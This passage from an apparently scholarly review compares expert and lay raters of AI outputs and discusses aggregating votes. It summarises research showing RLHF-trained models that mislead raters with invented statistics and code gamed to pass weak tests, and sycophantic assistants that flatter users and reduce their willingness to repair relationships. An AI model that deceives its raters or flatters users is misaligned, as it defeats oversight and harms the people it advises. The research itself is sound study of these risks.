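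Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts. They report a median of 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' middle score in one place and 0.20 in another, but the values they list for each question have a median of 0.33. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 with the experts, but it had an advantage because its instructions included worked examples, whereas most of the crowdworkers had little or no training.

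The medians conceal large differences between questions:

- Crowdworkers did well when asked whether a reply expressed warmth or concern (0.70 with the experts) and whether it was relevant (0.56). These values are at least as high as most of those between individual experts on the same questions.
- They did badly on whether a reply would make someone feel understood (0.20) or seen (0.14), and on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions (0.12). Gemini did little better than the crowd on dismissal, at 0.17.

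In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged the person to say more. In 48% of the conversations in one dataset where the experts saw dismissal, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

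Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well. These higher scores may explain some of the low agreement, because this version of kappa falls when one rater always scores a point higher, even if both raters rank the replies in the same order.

For six of the questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had sought support. The crowd's median agreement with them was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. If a supportive reply is meant to make someone feel supported, this is a serious point in favour of lay raters, because the recipient is the best authority on how the reply felt.

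Kumar and colleagues are cautious about this result. People who ask for help may rate a reply kindly out of politeness, and crowdworkers may do the same, so the two groups' scores could be similar even if neither noticed anything the experts missed. That doubt is reasonable, but the results don't show that politeness is the whole explanation. The experts may have been answering a different question. They judged whether a reply followed good practice, and a reply can do that without comforting the person who receives it.

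A developer checking whether replies follow the methods counsellors teach would still do better to use experts, or even a well-instructed model, than untrained crowdworkers.

### How good the expert standard is

All these comparisons treat the experts as the standard, which assumes that experts broadly agree. In some fields they don't.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health topics such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and discussing practice ratings. They then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of any potential harm.

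The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. When all the ratings were pooled, differences between the responses accounted for only about 27% of the variation in scores.

Agreement was lowest on whether the AI had been clear about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale, because they would give a high score only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the AI to suggest professional help and not claim to be offering therapy. When that psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave a 2.

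In interviews, the three raters described different priorities. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The strictest was concerned about cultural context and how little an AI knows about a user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that these are coherent clinical philosophies and an average of the three scores represents none of them.

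That is convincing for the question of limits, where each psychiatrist applied a clear rule, but less so for everything else. Jafari and colleagues describe the strictest psychiatrist as also the most worried about harm, because this person gave the highest harm scores. Elsewhere, though, they say that 5 was the best score on every scale. If so, those harm scores would mean that this psychiatrist considered the responses safer than the other psychiatrists did.

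The low correlations also exaggerate the disagreement. An intraclass correlation will be low if most responses are similar in quality, even when the raters' scores are not far apart. Here the scores typically deviated by about half a point on a five-point scale. Raters disagreed more on responses about suicide (0.60 points) than about ADHD (0.46), which is worrying for anyone who wants to train a model on such scores, but the difference is small.

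Much of the disagreement might disappear if the instructions answered the questions the psychiatrists were deciding for themselves. If a developer required a chatbot to always state that it is an AI, all three could check whether it had, but the developer would have made the choice that its experts could not agree on. No lay raters scored these responses, so the study doesn't show whether psychiatrists agree more or less than other people would.

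Lawyers did better, at least when researchers asked them in the right way. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 realistic tasks from commercial legal practice, such as revising an indemnity clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for jurors. For each task, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored some documents against a rubric, a detailed list of things that earn or lose points, and compared others in pairs, picking the better one.

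The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels. It is 1 if the order is perfect and −1 if it is reversed. With three items, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Pairwise choices averaged 0.908 across the tasks, so most tasks came out in exactly the intended order. Rubric scores averaged 0.150, hardly better than shuffling the documents. Pairwise choices also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

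This result supports the simple format that most preference data use. Experienced lawyers can apparently recognise better work without listing what makes it better, and using a list can make their judgement worse. A rubric may leave out anything its author didn't think of, such as whether a memo would persuade a judge.

But the 0.908 figure combines many lawyers' verdicts. Yang and colleagues collected 1,530 pairwise choices, an average of 51 for each task. A practising lawyer's individual choice between two documents agreed with the intended order only 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores.

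The order of quality came from the prompts. A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and considered this one realistic, but nobody established independently that each supposedly better document was better law. If the prompts mainly changed how thorough or polished the work looked, raters comparing pairs would notice at once, while scores from a rubric based on particular legal points might rightly not reflect the difference. Giving the same pairs to people with no legal training would be a good test of this. If they recovered the order nearly as well, the task wouldn't have required much legal knowledge.

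Experts also find it difficult to say what they are looking for. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. The experts later described their backgrounds, their scoring criteria and their reasons for some of the scores. The researchers then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores, and varied how much of this information they gave it.

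The model's predictions of experts' scores became less accurate for seven of the nine experts when it received their stated criteria as well as their background. Its predictions improved for one expert and did not change for the other. Adding the explanations of examples produced the same split.

Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgement partly consists of knowledge that people can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. A third possible explanation is that the model wasn't capable of the task. Its predictions matched the experts' exact scores less than 40% of the time even with background information alone, and the researchers' method was designed to change single facts in a model, not to teach it a page of criteria. The study is therefore weak evidence about how experts think, though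 it is better evidence that a developer can't replace experts by giving a model their stated rules.

### Who counts as an expert

The nine experts in that study came from language technology research and the IT industry. They were therefore well qualified to judge whether a proposal was technically sound, but not obviously to judge the size of a market, which they were also asked to do. Some of them may have known no more about that question than a lay rater.

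Crowdwork platforms make the problem worse because they often rely on people to report their own expertise. In a 2026 study on pronouns, crowdworkers who declared themselves language experts scored 68.5%, while the other crowdworkers scored 69.0%. The self-declared experts may have been sincere, since someone who speaks three languages or has taught English could tick the box for language expert without having practised the task the researchers set.

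Goldman's distinction between expertise and a reputation for it applies even more strongly when people call themselves experts. The better studies in this section required evidence of expertise other than the raters' own claims. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited from selective writing programmes, Jafari and colleagues used certified psychiatrists, and Yang and colleagues used practising lawyers.

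### When experience produces good judgement

These results look inconsistent. Training helped translators and made writers agree with one another, but three trained psychiatrists still disagreed widely. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, offers an explanation for this kind of pattern. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, including those of professionals. Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds without being able to say how. They wrote the article to find out where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most points.

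Kahneman and Klein both regarded skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A fire commander sees smoke behaving in a certain way, remembers what happened in similar fires and orders everyone out. Such intuition is reliable only if what a person can observe is regularly connected with what happens next, and the person has had enough practice to learn those connections, with prompt and clear feedback on mistakes. Chess meets both conditions, while picking individual shares or forecasting politics a decade ahead meets neither. Kahneman and Klein added that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people feel equally sure of intuitions they have had no chance to test, and that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another.

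Translation fits this account well. The original text shows whether a phrase is wrong, and translators have editors who correct them within days.

The study of empathy partly fits this account. The experts agreed most when the words themselves contained the relevant cues, as when they judged whether a supporter had given practical advice or asked about the other person's experience. They agreed less about whether a reply communicated understanding. A lack of feedback may explain why they were so poor at predicting how the people seeking support felt. Someone who learns to assess transcripts by comparing notes with other assessors gets very little feedback from the person in the conversation.

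Creative writing is a harder case because the feedback MFA students get, though constant and rapid, consists of the opinions of teachers and other students. They could become excellent at predicting what trained readers will admire without learning anything about what is good, if there is a difference. Expert agreement on quality rose from 0.41 for the prompted text to 0.67 after fine-tuning removed the clichés, so the experts must have been responding to more than clichés that identified the text as machine-written.

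Psychiatrists work under poor conditions for learning to judge a single message, because they may never find out what a patient did after reading it. On suicide, Jafari and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which clinicians' predictions of risk were only slightly better than chance. Kahneman and Klein would expect unreliable intuitions under these conditions, and the psychiatrists did disagree most about suicide, self-harm and psychosis. But their sharpest disagreement was over whether an AI must disclose that it is an AI. This is a dispute about what a chatbot ought to do, so feedback about patients could not settle it entirely, and a theory of skill isn't meant to explain it.

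Lawyers can have expert judgement in some tasks but not others, a pattern Kahneman and Klein described in professionals generally. Court outcomes give lawyers poor feedback, since a strong brief can lose because of the facts and the verdict may take years. But senior lawyers correct their juniors' drafts all the time. A lawyer could therefore be good at judging whether a memo is competent but poor at judging whether it will win the case. *JudgmentBench* tested something close to the first ability and didn't test the second.

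Business proposals give raters the least chance to learn from outcomes, because most are never carried out and the rest take years to succeed or fail. Lin and colleagues found that a model matched experts' scores more easily on qualities that anyone could check in the proposal's text than on those that required outside knowledge or a value judgement, although this may reflect the model's limits more than the experts'.

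The same two conditions explain where lay raters are competent. Everyone has had years of practice at conversation, with feedback such as a smile, a puzzled look or an abrupt change of subject. It makes sense, then, that crowdworkers matched the experts on whether a reply was warm and to the point. They have had much less practice at noticing when a kind-sounding reply dismisses someone's feelings, because people who feel dismissed often go quiet.

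People can learn almost nothing from personal experience about whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure tablet. Strain on the kidneys usually causes no symptoms at first, so feeling fine after a week of taking both is prompt but misleading feedback. A pharmacist's own experience isn't much better, since customers rarely come back to report their blood tests. Pharmacists know about the risk mainly from clinical studies in which researchers measured kidney function in many patients. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but on questions like this one the expert's advantage comes mostly from knowing what others recorded, which a lay rater can also look up.

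## Tests against correct answers and real benefit

When lay raters disagree with experts, the experts may be wrong. Some questions allow a firmer test, such as whether a computer program passes its tests or whether a character in a story wore a disguise. Researchers can score each verdict on these questions against a correct label, an answer fixed independently of the raters. Advice seldom has one correct answer, but researchers can still check whether people prefer the advice that benefits them.

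### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They had people judge the model's answers from before and after this training.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, the model picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Three to five people had already answered each question with no time limit, and their answers determined the correct label. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

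Wen and colleagues tried three training signals. Two were reward models for the reading task, one fitted to 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena and the other to people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. In a pilot, raters had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated the raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

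The raters were competent. The readers were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, chosen from 45 after a trial run. They had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

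| Training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved under any of the three signals. The last column shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

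Of every 100 wrong answers to such reading questions, readers accept about 47 before the developer trains the model on Chatbot Arena votes and 70 afterwards. The number they catch therefore falls from 53, about what they would catch by tossing a coin, to 30, which is clearly worse than chance.

Approval rose by 9.4 points and rating errors by 7.4. If correctness stayed level, about nine in ten of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. By the same calculation, practically all of the extra approvals in programming went to wrong answers.

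About three-quarters of the readers made more mistakes after the model was trained on Arena votes, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The raters had not become careless either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Training changed how the wrong answers looked. The original model's arguments were often contradictory or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model's arguments were consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence. One reader accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests a student was likely to try. One of its programs passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's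 tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the student found the error on the first try.

The students' verdicts also correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the programs worked (0.49). A developer who checked these verdicts in the usual way, by measuring agreement, would have overestimated their accuracy.

These results mainly reflect the time limit. The raters had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, which takes most adults about a quarter of an hour to read. People without a time limit had answered the same questions well enough to supply the correct labels. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' ability, so their data can't show how much more time or training would have helped.

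### A flaw in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a serious criticism of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the reading experiment with the original code and found that each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before showing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. A model in this position can't work out the right answer, and the reward model can't check its answer, so the model can only learn to sound right.

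Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required a newer language model that could take in longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. With a reward model fitted to general human preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, the language model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

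They did not repeat the part with human raters or retrain the programming model. The training code for that model had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

The original researchers replied that missing information is realistic, because human judges don't read long sources either. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentioned these features and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs. They accepted that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. The best-known case is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

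The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about raters much less. However the model came to write its arguments, competent readers who had access to the story accepted 70% of the wrong ones. The reply also has an uncomfortable implication for leaderboards. A reward model that never sees the story is in much the same position as a voter who never opens a source, and Chatbot Arena doesn't require voters to open one.

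### Confidence in place of checking

Raters who don't check an answer must base their vote on something else. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone is part of it. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers on Prolific then marked each answer for factual errors and other faults, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

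| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The crowd's error rate was about an eleventh of the researchers' for assertive answers and more than half of it for cautious ones.

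Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing. They also checked only 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the 24.6% represents only about 15 errors. The assertive answers may therefore not really have contained more errors than the others. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

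Crowdworkers were told to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts, but few probably did so thoroughly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers, look for seven kinds of error and give an overall score.

A second group of crowdworkers gave only overall scores, from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues calculated that refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the material in the prompt lowered them much less. Across the later answers, the correlation between overall scores and perceived assertiveness was 0.68, although this may be partly because good answers sound more assured.

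Noticing one flaw in an answer can also make people rate its other qualities lower. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though such an answer is no more likely to be false. People who had just looked for specific errors did give overall scores that reflected those errors somewhat more closely.

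### Length and polish

Crowdworkers can also overlook errors that take no research to spot. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, some had factual errors and some had spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

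They collected votes on pairs of these answers from 377 workers on Mechanical Turk and from 20 people they called experts, and turned the votes into Elo ratings:

| Answer | Crowdworkers | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which means the long answer would win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win about 69% of the time.

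One of the answers with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. In Goldman's terms, these errors are exoteric, meaning a novice could recognise them from ordinary knowledge. Many crowdworkers must have read too quickly to notice them, or noticed them and not cared.

The experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in stress or any of the other subjects, and Wu and Aji had removed questions that required specialist knowledge. Both groups were therefore lay raters on these subjects, but the experts did much better than the crowdworkers. The experts took about two minutes per pair. Crowdworkers had to wait at least 20 seconds before voting, but nothing ensured that they spent that time reading. The result tentatively suggests that a developer can get better votes from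 lay raters who read carefully and write well, but the experts judged only 200 pairs, compared with 5,280 for the crowd.

Preferring longer answers can be reasonable, unless raters treat length as a sign of accuracy. A correct answer of 100 words usually contains more useful advice than one of 50, and both groups rated it higher. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until answers became repetitive, as a sensible reader's would.

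Wu and Aji also tried a remedy much like the one Coyne recommends, asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4's verdicts on accuracy improved considerably, but the crowdworkers' did not improve significantly. Asking about accuracy separately helps only if the rater finds out whether the answer is accurate.

More recent evidence suggests that people aren't aware of which features sway them. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. People who said they valued a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on measures of that quality taken from the text itself.

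One explanation is that people reward answers for seeming to have a quality rather than for having it. Another is that the measures were poor, since a computer can count hedging words or measure reading difficulty more easily than it can recognise a helpful answer.

### Agreement with the user

Raters can also favor answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it matches users' beliefs or flatters them at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four writing tasks. They looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views.

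The researchers also compared correct answers with well-written sycophantic ones. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer. Wen and colleagues point out that, for the human part of this work, the researchers had explicitly told a model to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that people can fall for such answers, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would produce them.

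Agreement with the user is a crude measure of flattery, because the user may be right. If someone writes that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, an answer that agrees is accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore graded agreement by whether the user's claim was valid. It examined votes from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's 2022 dataset and a third dataset, Community Alignment.

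The answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, the size of the effect varied between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data push models towards agreement in some cases, depending on the subject, the user and the instructions to raters, but do not teach them to flatter in general.

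This is a fair correction to the idea that lay raters simply vote for whichever model agrees with them, but their remaining bias towards agreement may still do harm. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so a small preference in the votes can have a larger effect on the finished model. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers by a reward model's scores sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic.

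### Preference and benefit

Nobody can supply a correct answer to a question about a quarrel or a career, but researchers can ask people why they prefer one adviser to another and study how the advice affects them.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with three AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The order of the conversations and the choice of topic made no significant difference.

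People who chose the sycophantic system were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging system more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

These participants meet Mill's condition for competent judges of pleasures, since they had tried all the options. Their choice is good evidence about which system is pleasant to talk to, and most of them didn't claim it was evidence of anything else. A developer would be wrong to treat the votes as a judgement of the advice. Nearly half of the participants also preferred one of the other two systems to the flattering one.

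*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured effects on the users themselves. Compared with an AI that did not flatter, a sycophantic one had these effects on the study's rating scales:

- Users rated its answers 0.38 higher for quality, trusted it about 0.3 more and were 0.51 more inclined to come back.
- They felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.08.
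- They were less likely to try to repair the relationship in question, by 0.53.

The system that received better ratings therefore left people surer of themselves and less willing to make peace. The researchers also tested whether some kinds of people were more susceptible. The only difference that remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons was that people who already thought well of AI became even more convinced that they were right. Familiarity with AI did not reliably protect people from these effects.

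Repairing a relationship isn't always good. A person whose friend has treated them badly may be right not to apologise, and an average can't separate such cases from the rest. The study also measured people's intentions, which may differ from what they did. The increase in certainty is harder to defend, because an adviser that has heard one side of a quarrel has no good reason to make that side much more confident. Users nevertheless gave higher ratings to the adviser that did this.

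People can also prefer explanations that improve their accuracy less. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared ways for an AI to explain things to people judging whether information was reliable. A style called scaffold explanation improved their accuracy most and led to the deepest reflection, but it came third in their order of preference.

Users may have had good reasons for ranking this style third, which isn't outright rejection. Explanations that make people think take effort, and nobody wants to make it for every trivial question. The researchers suggest telling users about this trade-off and letting them choose according to how much is at stake. But a developer who trained on these users' votes would move away from the style that helped them most, and couldn't tell from the votes that this was a mistake.

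### Where lay verdicts follow the truth

The same studies also contain good evidence that lay raters can judge some things reliably. In Hosking and colleagues' attention check, crowdworkers rated the answer to the wrong prompt below the other answer more than 97% of the time. The share of answers they marked as off-topic differed from the researchers' by at most about four percentage points in any style. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another more about whether an answer had refused a request (0.94 on a scale similar to kappa) than about factual errors (0.64).

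Even Wu and Aji's crowdworkers responded to accuracy when length didn't interfere. Among the long answers in good English, they rated the correct ones highest (1091), followed by those with one minor error (1074), several minor errors (1032) and several major errors (1025). The order is right, but the differences are small. Crowdworkers would prefer the correct answer to the one with several major errors only about 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts.

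The students in Wen and colleagues' study rejected about 70% of the original model's wrong programs. They could run the code, and many of the faults caused an obvious failure on the first test.

The retraining by Chandna and colleagues supports ordinary voters' judgement less directly. Their reward model had learned from general human preferences, and once its input included the story, training against it produced more correct answers. Learning from votes evidently didn't prevent it from rewarding accuracy. But much of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones probably came from the underlying language model, which had learned to interpret text before it was trained on any votes.

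In these tasks, the fault was visible in the answer itself, or the rater had a quick way of exposing it. Anyone who reads the prompt can spot an irrelevant paragraph or a refusal, and anyone who runs a faulty program can see it crash. But a lay rater can't tell a false statement about how ibuprofen affects the kidneys from a true one without a reliable source and enough time to read it. Wen and colleagues' readers had the source on their screens but only enough time to read about a fifth of it, and they were wrong about 40% of the time even before the model learned to persuade them.

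## What adding up many votes can and cannot repair

Wen and colleagues' readers judged about 60% of answers correctly before the model learned to persuade them. One such reader is of little use to a developer, but a hundred might be useful. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when adding up many people's votes helps.

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance *p* of being right and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above 50%, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below 50%, a majority is right less often than a single voter, and larger groups do worse.

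With three voters at 60%, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of voters *n*, the calculation adds up the chances of every winning number *k*:

P(majority right) = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

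| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 30% of the time | 22% | 8% | Almost never |

A voter who is right 45% of the time is only slightly worse than a coin flip, but a majority of 101 such voters is wrong 84% of the time. The last row resembles Wen and colleagues' study, in which readers caught only about 30% of the model's wrong answers after its training. If all those answers were equally hard to catch and the readers judged independently, the majority of a panel of 11 would catch about 8% of them.

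The theorem also supports relying on the combined votes of lay raters. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers would choose a correct long answer over one with several major errors only about 59% of the time. If that figure held for every such pair, a majority vote of 101 independent crowdworkers would be correct about 97% of the time. With enough raters, each needs to be only slightly better than chance on the question at hand. If the question is purely one of taste, neither option is correct and the theorem doesn't apply.

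### Lay crowds that matched specialists

Small crowds have sometimes done as well as Condorcet's reasoning suggests they could. In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues, in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to do five language tasks that specialists had already done. When workers rated the emotions in news headlines, the average of about four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's. In another task, ten workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and their majority answer matched the expert label about 90% of the time.

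These tasks required little beyond a good command of English. Most of the workers had spoken English all their lives, so they were more qualified for the tasks than the label "lay rater" suggests.

Fact-checking is a harder test. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues showed 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening sentences of articles from a set of 207 that Facebook had flagged for checking, while three professional fact-checkers researched the full articles. The average rating of ten to twenty laypeople, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another (roughly 0.62).

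That comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three people's ratings is steadier than any one person's and therefore easier to correlate with. If fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, a fourth would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.72. The crowd therefore matched a modest standard, and the fact-checkers were unanimous on only about half the articles. Still, the laypeople reached that standard by reading a few lines of each article, which makes the method attractive for sorting a large number of articles quickly.

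Readers of American news also have relevant knowledge. They know which claims sound absurd, and balancing the crowd politically lets one side's errors offset the other's. Nobody can balance a crowd this way on ibuprofen's effects on the kidneys, because most people know nothing that would incline them towards one answer or the other.

### Votes that are wrong together

Independence is the condition that real raters are most likely to break. Statisticians estimate the damage with a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth:

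effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the average correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the raters always err together. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes are equivalent to 100 / 10.9, or about 9, independent votes. Collecting 10,000 votes raises this to just under 10, because the total cannot exceed 1/*r*. Nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 73% of the time, compared with about 98% for a hundred such voters.

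This can happen even if raters never talk to one another, as long as they respond to the same cue. Suppose that on 70% of questions the correct answer sounds more confident, and each rater is right 75% of the time. On the other 30%, the wrong answer sounds more confident, and each rater is right 25% of the time. A majority of 101 raters will then be right about 70% of the time, because it will get nearly every question of the first kind right and nearly every question of the second kind wrong, and adding more raters won't improve this. A developer who tests individual raters will find that they are right 60% of the time overall, and may wrongly expect the majority to be right 98% of the time.

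Within each kind of question, these votes are independent, but the errors are concentrated on the same questions, where a persuasive model can do the most harm. Changes in wording, such as the one that altered the ratings of the nuclear reactor requests, also shift many raters' judgements in the same direction.

Recruiting people who make different mistakes helps more than recruiting more people. If 200 raters from one group have errors correlated at 0.1, their votes are worth fewer than 10 independent ones. Two groups of 100 with the same correlation inside each group, but none between them, are worth about 18.

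### Raters who ask the same chatbot

Raters who consult the same AI model also make the same mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people labelling texts with several plausible labels. Some saw a language model's suggestions. These made them more confident but no faster, and they adopted so many that the overall distribution of labels changed. Language models scored significantly higher when graded against the resulting labels.

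How much it matters that raters copy a model's verdict depends on how many of them do it. Suppose some share of raters copy the same model, and the model is right as often as they would have been. The correlation between two raters' votes is then the square of that share. If 1% copy, 100 votes carry about as much information as 99 independent votes. If 30% copy, they carry as much as about 10, and if 80% copy, fewer than 2.

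The best measurement so far suggests that the share of AI-assisted submissions is low, at least on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. Although 68% used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. The rate of assisted submissions did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

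About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, as most preference data do. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment. Where the instructions explicitly banned AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. The 1% estimate could be too low, since three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues couldn't observe. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT.

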